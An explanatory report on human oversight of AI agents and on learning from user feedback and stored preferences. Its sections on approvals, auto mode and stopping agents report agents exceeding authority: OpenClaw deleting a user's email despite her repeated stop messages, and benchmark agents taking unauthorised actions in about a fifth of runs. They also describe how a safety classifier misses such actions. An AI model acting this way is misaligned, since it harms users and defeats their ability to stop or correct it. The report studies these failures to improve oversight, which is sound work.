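| Action | Can Mara undo it? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Search for fares, read her calendar | Nothing to undo | Lets it pass |
| Add a provisional trip to her calendar | Yes, by deleting the entry | Lets it pass and records it |
| Buy a fully refundable ticket at the usual price | Yes, until the refund deadline | Checks it against her request |
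| Tell a client when she will arrive | No | Asks her |
| Buy a ticket that pays out only a voucher | No | Asks her |

Such a system could need very few prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model working from limited context classified only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface as irreversible. Asking about those alone would mean eight prompts per thousand actions. The share would be higher for a travel agent, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Whether to ask also depends on more than reversibility. An email reminding Mara of her own flight can't be unsent but does no harm, and a mistake in a shared database might take a day's work to undo.

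Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, sorts actions in a similar way. Anthropic describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass immediately, as do actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also pass, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to a separate model.

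That model reads the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken justification could skew its decision. It has to determine what the action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. If a user writes "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from the team's shared server, the check should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

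The check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reconsiders only the actions that the first has flagged. In Anthropic's March figures, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A developer could reduce misses by staying closer to the first stage's setting, but the extra false alarms might lead users to switch the check off, as many had done with the prompts.

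In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which didn't clearly cover overwriting the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar finding from outside Anthropic, that automatic permission systems missed some oversteps when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Only the user knows what she meant, so asking her would be most useful in these cases.

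When the check blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but an agent may retry something similar after a mistaken block. Either way, a run of blocks suggests that the agent and the check are using different interpretations of what the user wants, which she can clarify. But this rule doesn't stop a dangerous action that the check allows the first time.

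Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users will therefore see few approval prompts without having decided to give them up.

The prompts that remain can be better than the old ones. Drawing on its interviews, *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. Mara's prompt might read, "Pay $310. If you cancel, you get a $250 voucher and no cash." The Singapore Consensus also proposes relaxing approval requirements when an agent has proved reliable. The agent's performance is a better basis for this than the user's past approvals, because a tired user approves good and bad actions alike.

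### Watching and interrupting

With fewer approval prompts, the user's role shifts towards watching the agent and stepping in. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they already did this. The developers did four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result.

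Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, measured how automatic approval and interruptions change as users gain experience with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

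Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users eventually changing the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

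A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show that users catch more mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped in time, or how many they failed to notice while watching.

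Long tasks are harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 by early January 2026, and few people will watch a log that long in case something goes wrong. On the company's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% for the most complex. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in digital and physical settings, also raises the problem of supervising many agents at once. Users who rarely need to step in may also lose the skill to do it well.

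The agent can relieve the user of some of this by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also paused to clarify vague requests (13%) and to seek approval before an action (11%). These counts don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

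Anthropic concludes that it is too early for rules to prescribe how people oversee agents, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its later experiment with the 1,053 testers supports the point about approvals. There is much less evidence for its other claim, that watching and intervening protects people better. According to the same review, tests of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and quickly they intervene, and whether they can recover, not just whether the product has an approval button.

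### What makes a stop work

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat messages, kept deleting Summer Yue's email. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. She told another user that she had become overconfident because the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, Windows Central reports in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

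Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier conversation to make room (a step called compaction), which removed her condition but kept the task of clearing the inbox. In a screenshot that Willison describes, she asks at 6:00 p.m. what the agent is doing. Over the next three minutes she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she reached the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes.

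OpenClaw did have a working stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told Yue the program was hard-coded to recognize a message consisting only of "stop". Her longer messages apparently went to the model as ordinary conversation. *Steering queue*, part of OpenClaw's current documentation, explains that by default the agent finishes all the tool calls it has just requested before the program adds such a message to the context. The model then takes the message into account when deciding what to do next. If one of those tool calls is a loop that deletes every old email, the model sees the message only after the emails have been deleted.

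Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026), released soon afterward, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases and made the program accept punctuation after them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists all three of Yue's commands. But a phrase works only if it is the whole message. Someone who writes "Stop, those are my tax receipts" still relies on the model to read the message in time and obey it.

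A dependable stop should therefore act on the harness, which runs the tools, and not depend on the model's understanding or the user's choice of words under stress. OpenClaw has a setting for this that makes any new message abort the current run. Replit's *message queue* documentation describes a more visible solution for its coding agent, with a Stop button that interrupts the current turn and separate controls for sending guidance or queuing the next request. Separating stopping from redirecting means the user doesn't have to wonder how the system will interpret her.

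Yue's original condition was similarly fragile because it existed only as text in the conversation. The agent later wrote it into its memory file as a permanent rule, which would survive compaction but still depend on the model following it. If the harness had refused every deletion until she approved it, the model could have lost her instruction without harming the inbox. The details of this case come mainly from Yue's posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes them to her. Yue also said she hadn't worked out whether leftover instructions to "be proactive" played a part.

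Stopping an agent, even instantly, doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose Mara's agent is moving her trip by a day, and she presses stop after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. She is left without a ticket. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore lists restoring a safe state as a separate ability from pausing the agent and revoking its credentials so that it can no longer use her accounts. Developers can make recovery easier by having agents move files to the trash instead of erasing them, or hold a new seat before cancelling the old one. Sent messages and final payments may be impossible to reverse, so agents should ask before taking those actions.

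### Noticing that an agent has gone too far

Yue saw her emails disappearing, but many oversteps are harder to notice because the agent delivers what the user asked for and does something extra along the way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, open *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with a case much like Yue's. A user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent returns a good list but has already deleted some promotions. She lost nothing she wanted, but she had asked only for suggestions.

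Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which agents exceeded their authority and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that the user hasn't authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but hasn't authorised it to post there from the user's account. The test environment always allowed an agent to finish the task properly, but didn't block the unauthorised actions. Four models each ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, making 6,864 runs.

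The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness. Overall, the rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents were known to have overstepped, so these figures don't show how often agents overstep in everyday tasks. They also counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, so agents may have committed others.

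A user who waits for signs of failure would miss most oversteps. The agent overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which it completed the task, about the same as the overall rate. Only 1.5% of all runs combined an overstep with an unfinished task. A user who sees steady progress and a correct result has little reason to press stop, and may learn what else the agent did only if the system lists its actions.

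A check that blocks only harmful actions wouldn't catch every overstep either. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting the harmless oversteps through may be acceptable for a deleted promotion, but it would give the user a false idea of how closely her agent follows instructions. The check needs to compare actions with what she asked for, which is the judgement Claude Code's check most often gets wrong.

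Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But they didn't randomly assign in which runs the agents asked, so the runs with a question may have differed in other ways. For instance, the limits of the request may have been easier to notice. The agents consulted the user in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

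Asking for approval may protect real users less than these figures suggest. The user in the experiment was another model, which was always available and had instructions to refuse any overstep an agent proposed. The paid testers, by contrast, approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

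## What users tell the agent afterwards, in words and in behaviour

Suppose Mara, distracted by her meeting, approves the ticket that is refundable only as a voucher. When the itinerary arrives, she might click thumbs-down or write back that she wanted one refundable in cash. Both are explicit feedback, which a user gives on purpose. She might instead cancel the ticket and book another one herself, or stop using the agent. This behaviour is implicit feedback, from which the developer has to infer what she thought.

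### Ratings, comments and replies

Mara can give a thumbs-down with one click. It shows that she is unhappy, but not whether the problem is the fare, the departure time or how long the agent took. A thumbs-up can mislead, because she may click it before reading the refund terms.

In a comparison, the user chooses between two results, such as two draft itineraries. She has to read both, and the agent has to do the work twice. This rules out comparing purchased tickets, since the agent would have to buy both sets. Her choice shows which itinerary she prefers but not whether either is acceptable. If she doesn't want non-refundable fares and both itineraries use them, she still has to pick one.

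A written comment takes more effort but can explain what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had two models try to improve the answers with different levels of feedback. The smaller model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The larger model fixed 86% with no feedback and 96% with the full correction. The simulated feedback was written to match the planted error, whereas a real user may misdiagnose the problem.

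Users often give feedback by replying to the agent. This takes little extra effort, since they want the result fixed anyway, but the system has to distinguish corrections from ordinary next requests. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, includes rules for doing this. A user who answers the agent's question or moves on to the next step isn't objecting. A question counts as a correction if it casts doubt on something the agent chose. By these rules, "Can you add a suitcase?" is a new request, while "Why didn't you pick a fare with a cash refund?" is a correction.

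### Edits, kept work and abandoned tasks

If Mara rewrites the agent's email to a client, her edit shows exactly what she wanted it to say. But she has done the work herself, and the edit doesn't show why she made it. She may have changed "Tuesday morning" to "Tuesday at noon" because the agent got the time wrong or because the meeting moved. The agent also has to respect the edit. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests this with coding agents by inserting a user's edit into the shared code and checking whether they build on it, work against it or do neither.

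Measuring whether users keep the agent's work is easy and takes no extra effort from them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the versions developers saved. When agents wrote nearly all of the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of the agents' output, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together.

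The higher figure could mean that the agents did better work or that users checked it less. The code that agents wrote almost alone also introduced about three times as many potential security flaws per line as the jointly written code. Differences in the kind of project might explain some of that gap, but it is still a good reason not to assume that work is good because users kept it.

Abandoned tasks are harder still to interpret. A user who leaves may be fed up or may already have what she needs. Some abandoned sessions never reach the developer's data. An automated grader gave the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded because users abandoned them, and each counted as zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

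### Complaints about facts and statements of taste

"This ticket only pays out a voucher" is a complaint about a fact that is true for any traveller, so it calls for a change in how the agent reads fare terms for everybody. "I'd rather have an aisle seat" expresses a personal preference and should affect only Mara's bookings, perhaps through a stored preference. A developer who confuses the two may give every traveller an aisle seat, or fix the voucher mistake only for Mara.

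Feedback that should apply to every user and feedback specific to one user are both common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether pieces of real feedback should apply to every user who asked the same question, and it classified 47.9% that way. In one example classified as not applying to everyone, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's classifications.

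Some remarks don't make clear whether the agent made a mistake or the user has unusual needs. If Mara writes "too expensive", the agent may have missed a cheaper fare, or she may have a smaller budget than most business travellers. The agent would have to check the available fares or ask her.

### Why people give little or poor feedback

For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and five mostly used chatbots for everyday questions. The experienced users often just repeated or rephrased the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another model or fixed the result by hand. The inexperienced users tended to give up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback.

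The interviews pointed to four barriers:

- The chatbot loses track of the goal, so users stop trying to steer it.
- Users can't easily check whether an answer is true or whether the chatbot has taken their feedback into account.
- Users struggle to put the problem into words, and the chatbot rarely asks questions that would help.
- Users give too little detail, while the chatbot leaves things out or makes changes nobody requested.

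For a second study, the researchers built a chatbot with tools for giving feedback. Users could attach comments to particular passages, compare two responses side by side, or open a separate panel where the model helped them work out what they wanted to say. Twenty people completed one writing task with this chatbot and another with ChatGPT.

With the aids, the share of feedback messages that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The messages were also more than twice as long. But they weren't measurably clearer, and people's ratings of the finished text hardly changed (3.91 out of 5, against 3.87 with ChatGPT). Nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

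The study shows that better tools can draw out more specific feedback, but not that the feedback leads to better results. The participants had all the aids at once, so the study can't show which ones helped. They were volunteers who had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, and they needed to give feedback to finish their text. Mara, by contrast, has less reason to write a careful comment once her trip is booked.

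In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected the feedback tools in 40 AI products, 8 of which had no way to give feedback. They then had 24 eBay staff each assess three existing tools, and tested their own prototype with 13 eBay users.

The users readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful answer. For more serious problems, some looked for another way to report them, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. They also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest output or the whole feature. Most liked having a list of common problems to pick from, and several thought the company was more likely to use feedback that combined a listed problem with a written comment. But most didn't realise they could pick more than one. The wording of such lists can also be confusing. One existing product let users report the AI for "being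 lazy", with no explanation of what that meant. Most of the existing tools the team assessed gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback, and some users doubted that anyone would read it.

The user tests were small, and participants imagined problems instead of running into them. The tests show whether people understood the prototype, but not whether they would use it in daily life or whether their feedback would improve the AI. eBay funded the work, employs two of the authors and reviewed the paper, although outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests.

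### How much usable feedback real conversations contain

Estimates of how often users give feedback in conversation vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 chatbot conversations and found feedback in 77 of them (35%). Sharma and colleagues cite the WildFeedback dataset, in which only 3.9% of about a million conversations contained feedback. Of the 101 pieces of feedback in the first study, 37 repeated or rephrased a request, 24 asked for clarification, 18 offered a correction, 13 said only that the answer was wrong, and 9 were positive.

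One reason for such gaps is that a conversation with a single user message can't contain feedback on the answer. The 2024 study's automatic search of a million conversations flagged feedback in 34% of those long enough to contain it, but in less than 12% of the total. The search was also unreliable. On the conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 58% of the feedback, and only 43% of what it flagged was correct.

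Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user reply in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later replies. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, because some users praised a chatbot for going along with harmful requests. Users routinely criticise coding agents, pushing back after about 46% of prompts in Baumann and colleagues' data.

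Finding complaints in a log is still error-prone. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. It reported 29,896, but a second check rejected 46% of them. In some of the rejected reports, the model had flagged something the agent did that the developer hadn't objected to. Of a sample of the reports that passed the check, 93% were genuine. Even a perfect search of the conversations would miss developers who rejected or rewrote the agent's work without saying so.

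Researchers also disagree about how useful the feedback is. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users had criticised, with and without access to the criticism. An automated scorer chose the version written with the criticism only 48% of the time when the scorer also had the criticism, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring is at fault. In their 2026 study, feedback from real users raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. Where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

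This is good evidence that automated judges can overlook real improvements. The size of the improvement is less certain, because a model was also used to check whether each problem was fixed. Its ratings agreed well with those of human reviewers on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

### Who answers

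Ratings can mislead even if every one of them is accurate, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to respond. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad:

| | Runs | Users who respond | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good runs, satisfied users** | 900 | 5% | 45 positive |
| **Bad runs, dissatisfied users** | 100 | 20% | 20 negative |

Of the 65 ratings the developer receives, 45 are positive, so the agent appears to succeed 69% of the time when its true rate is 90%.

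A change in who responds can also look like a change in the agent's performance. If a friendlier feedback form doubles the response rate of satisfied users to 10%, the developer gets 90 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. The apparent success rate rises to 82%, but the agent is no better. To correct for this, the developer needs to estimate the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, for example by checking a random sample of all runs, including those that users didn't rate. The example also assumes that users can recognise a bad result, whereas Mara would count as satisfied until she read the refund terms.

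Feedback in conversations is even more lopsided. The automatic search in the 2024 study found about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive, which makes sense because users can get a better answer by correcting the agent but not by thanking it. Users also seldom confirm that a problem is solved. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of the breakdowns they studied, but developers can't assume that the rest went unresolved.

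### Which step was to blame

Agents act far more often than users respond. Baumann and colleagues' data contain roughly nine tool calls for every user message. On a long task, the only feedback may be a single rating at the end, which gives the developer little idea of which step led to it.

Suppose Mara's agent takes 40 steps to book her trip and she then clicks thumbs-down. The agent made its mistake at step 12, when it saw the word "refundable" in the search results and didn't open the fare rules. If the developer blames all 40 steps equally, the agent may learn to avoid things it did well, such as finding flights that fit her calendar. If the developer blames only the last step, the payment, the agent may learn nothing about reading fare rules.

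Liu and colleagues treated each piece of feedback as a response to the chatbot's latest message, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Tang and colleagues gave their model whole sessions, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. The model still couldn't identify the cause of 27% of all breakdowns and about half of those involving faulty code. Often the log showed that something had failed but didn't include the files or program states needed to explain why.

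Delay makes the problem worse. Mara may not discover the voucher until she cancels the trip three weeks later. By then, the developer may have updated the model and the airline may have changed its website. The developer could rerun the task from step 12 with a different choice, but only if it had saved what the agent saw at that step. It may be easier to let Mara point to the part of the booking that was wrong, as participants in the writing study did when they attached comments to particular passages.

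### What a feedback tool should record and tell the user

To make Mara's complaint usable, a feedback tool should save her words together with the result or step they refer to. It should also save her original request, the agent's version, its actions and what each website or program returned. The developer needs to know how many users saw the form and didn't respond, and whether Mara later changed or cancelled the booking.

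Such a record may include her calendar and her messages to clients, so the tool should tell her what it will send and who can see it before she submits anything. In some of the products Frik and colleagues examined, users saw this information only after the tool had sent their vote. One participant in the user tests was unhappy to learn that the form would include a record of the session.

The study recommends thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons labelled with what they rate, followed by a list of six to eight common problems and a text box, all optional. Users should get a confirmation and have a few seconds to withdraw their feedback. Frik and colleagues also suggest allowing only one submission per output, because their participants found the alternatives confusing. That limit may suit a product description, but it would stop Mara from reporting the voucher three weeks after she gave the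 booking a thumbs-up. An agent's feedback tool should keep her original rating and let her add a dated correction.

The tool should also tell her who her feedback will affect. If the developer uses the voucher complaint to correct how the agent reads fare rules, the change will affect every traveller, but her preference for an aisle seat should affect only her own bookings. Until someone decides whether to act on a complaint, the tool should confirm that the company has received it without promising a fix.

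## Remembering one user's preferences and noticing when they change

Mara's agent can save her preference for refundable fares in its preference memory and book next month's trip without asking about it again. If she then moves to a job where meetings never change, she no longer needs refundable tickets, but the agent keeps buying them for an extra $40 per trip. Researchers call such a change preference drift. It is harder to handle than a missing preference, because the agent can detect that it has no note about refunds and ask her, but an outdated note gives it no reason to ask.

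### A loop with questions and corrections

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe a system built around this difference. PAHF, which came out of Meta and Princeton University in February 2026, keeps short notes about each user in ordinary language and leaves the model's weights alone. Each task has up to five steps:

1. The agent searches the user's notes for those closest in meaning to the request and the available options.
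2. If the request depends on a preference and no note covers it, the agent asks the user and saves the answer.
3. The agent acts.
4. If the user replies, a model decides whether the reply contains anything personal worth storing. "Thank you" doesn't, but "I prefer tea when I'm sleepy" does.
5. A model condenses the correction into a note and finds the most similar existing one. If the two are similar enough, it rewrites the old note to include the new information. Otherwise it adds a new note.

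Liang and colleagues give the example of a user called Kate. On the first day, the agent asks which drink she likes and records her answer, Coke. On the second day it brings her Coke, but she is sleepy and explains that she prefers tea at such times. On the third day it brings her tea, but by now she prefers coffee. Asking prevented a mistake on the first day. On the other two days the agent didn't ask because it had a note that seemed to fit, so only Kate's corrections could fix its mistakes.

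Much depends on how similar two notes must be before the agent merges them. If the threshold is too low, the agent may combine "aisle seat on long flights" and "window seat on short flights" into one muddled note. If it is too high, the agent may accumulate notes that contradict each other.

### What each kind of feedback prevents

Liang and colleagues also prove how many errors to expect from an agent with and without each kind of feedback. The table defines the symbols and gives values for a small example.

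| Symbol | Meaning | Mara's example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of tasks | 100 trips |
| K | The most times her preferences change | 2 |
| γ | Share of tasks that are ambiguous | 0.3 |
| k | Questions the agent asks before an ambiguous task | 1 |
| m | Possible answers to each question | 4 |

A task is ambiguous if even the best choice, given what the agent knows, has at least some fixed chance of being wrong.

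Without corrections, an agent's expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of trips, T, once preferences change. This is written Ω(T). Suppose Mara switches once from refundable to cheap fares, and the switch is equally likely to come at any of her T trips. Her requests look the same before and after, so an agent that gets no corrections can't tell when she switched. Its best plan is to switch halfway through, which still gets about T/4 trips wrong on average, or 25 out of 100. An agent that updates its note after the first complaint makes only one error per change, so at most K errors over K changes.

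If the agent asks no questions, its errors grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks, written Ω(γT). If each of Mara's 30 ambiguous trips has a 50% chance of going wrong, the agent gets 15 wrong on average. A well-chosen question with m possible answers cuts the chance of error to at most 1/m of what it was, so k questions cut it to at most m<sup>−k</sup>.

An agent that asks questions and also learns from corrections has an expected regret of

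O(K + γTm<sup>−k</sup>).

Regret is how many more errors an agent makes than one that always knows what the user wants, and O means regret grows no faster than the expression in brackets. For Mara, the expression comes to 2 + 0.3 × 100 × 1/4 = 9.5 errors. Asking a second question before each ambiguous trip lowers it to 2 + 30/16, or about 3.9.

These results assume that users answer truthfully, correct every error, and need to do so only once per change. Mara might not correct every error even if she is conscientious. A refundable ticket still gets her to Lyon when she no longer needs it to be refundable, so she may not notice that anything is wrong. After 20 trips, she would have wasted $800 without correcting the agent once.

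The proof that corrections are necessary also assumes that the agent asks only when its notes leave it unsure. An agent could instead recheck old notes from time to time. If it asked Mara before every tenth trip whether she still wanted refundable fares, a change in her preference would affect at most about ten trips, but she would have to answer ten questions per hundred trips. The rule for when to ask determines whether that is worthwhile, with p now including the chance that the note is out of date.

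### A test in which users change their minds

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household and shopping tasks, with GPT-4o running the agent. In the household tasks, a robot had to fetch or put away the right thing for each of 40 simulated users, who had unusual preferences that a model couldn't guess from common sense. Many preferences depended on the situation, such as what a user wanted to drink when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, the agent either chose one of three products for each of 20 simulated users or bought nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its features were, and many unacceptable products had just one unacceptable feature.

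The test had four phases, each with 30 tasks per household user or 45 per shopper. In the first, the agent started with an empty memory and learned from feedback. It then did new tasks without feedback, relying on its notes. Next, the users' preferences changed and the agent repeated the original learning tasks, many of which now had different right answers. Finally, it did another set of tasks without feedback. The table shows the success rates in the two phases without feedback.

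| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After household preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. It had confidently recorded users' old preferences in the first phase, so it rarely asked anything and kept acting on them. The same happened when GPT-4.1 ran the agent (35.1%, against 44.8% with no memory).

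Corrections account for most of PAHF's success. The agent that learned only from corrections came within 3.4 percentage points of PAHF in every column, and the difference on household tasks after users' preferences changed was too small to be meaningful. Asking users questions helped mainly in the first learning phase, where it prevented many early mistakes that are not included in the final scores.

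The shopping results fit the theory less well. The question-only agent improved after the change, and PAHF's score rose from 41.3% to 70.3%. By then the agents had been through a second round of learning, which may explain some of the rise, so the two shopping columns don't show how much the change itself lowered scores. After the change, PAHF still failed about 30% of the tasks in both settings.

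Real users would probably give the agent less information than the simulated ones did. When the shopping agent chose wrongly, a program told it exactly which feature was unacceptable. In one household example, the simulated user says her preferences have completely flipped, then names both the old favourite and the new one. A real user might write only "not this again". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way of handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

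### Learning from edits

Users who don't explain what they want may still fix the result themselves. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent infers a written preference from such edits. Their algorithm, CIPHER, compares the agent's draft with the user's version. If the changes are more than minor, a model writes a short description that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the agent's prompt.

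Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted a different style for each kind of document. They measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user had to insert, delete or replace. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced this editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In a small check with three people, edits averaged 211 tokens with CIPHER and 98 when the agent was given the correct preference, which suggests that CIPHER still had much to learn.

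Two simpler methods inferred a single preference and applied it to every document. They reduced editing somewhat for emails, but increased it for summaries by 20% and 35% compared with learning nothing. If an agent has learned to write playful summaries for children and then summarizes a research paper the same way, it will annoy the user, who would have made fewer changes to a plain summary.

### How widely a correction should apply

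Suppose Mara asks her agent to book a weekend in Lisbon with her sister. The dates are fixed, but the agent's memory contains the note "Mara wants refundable fares", so it spends an extra $80 on two refundable tickets. She wanted refundable fares because her meetings tend to move, but the note left out the reason and the kind of trip. A better note would be "For work trips, buy fares refundable in cash, because meetings move." If she changes jobs, the reason would also help the agent notice that the preference might have lapsed.

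Agents often apply preferences too widely, even when the context makes the mistake obvious. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models the stored preferences of ten invented users, such as a liking for jokes, emojis or the nickname "Rambo", and asked them to write formal messages, for instance to a bank or a tax office. GPT-5.2 applied 41.0% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.5%. Both applied 87–89% of the suitable ones. All the models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting didn't cause the errors.

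Instructing the models to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's rate of wrong use to 12.8% and GPT-5.2's to 21.5%, while their use of suitable preferences fell by less than four points. Yoon and colleagues stress that the problem didn't disappear, but this is a large gain from a simple change. It may not carry over to Mara's weekend, because the researchers kept only clear-cut cases, and a refundable fare doesn't look out of place on a trip to Lisbon.

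A stored preference can also override what the user has just asked for. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant told their companion they wanted something iced that day to cool down, but it kept reminding them not to have anything cold.

### Turning a correction into a rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, first released in June 2026) is a system for coding agents that tries to work out the scope of a correction before storing it. When a user complains, a model looks for a requirement that should outlast the current task. It records this as a rule that states what the agent should do, where the rule applies, and any conditions or exceptions. It then compares the rule with those already stored and revises or replaces an old one if necessary.

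The user's wording often shows how far an instruction applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no lasting rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates one for that project. If someone who usually wants short answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored preference doesn't change, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. Similarly, "the cheap one is fine this time" would affect only Mara's current booking. If the system can't tell what a remark means or how far it should apply, it doesn't create an active rule.

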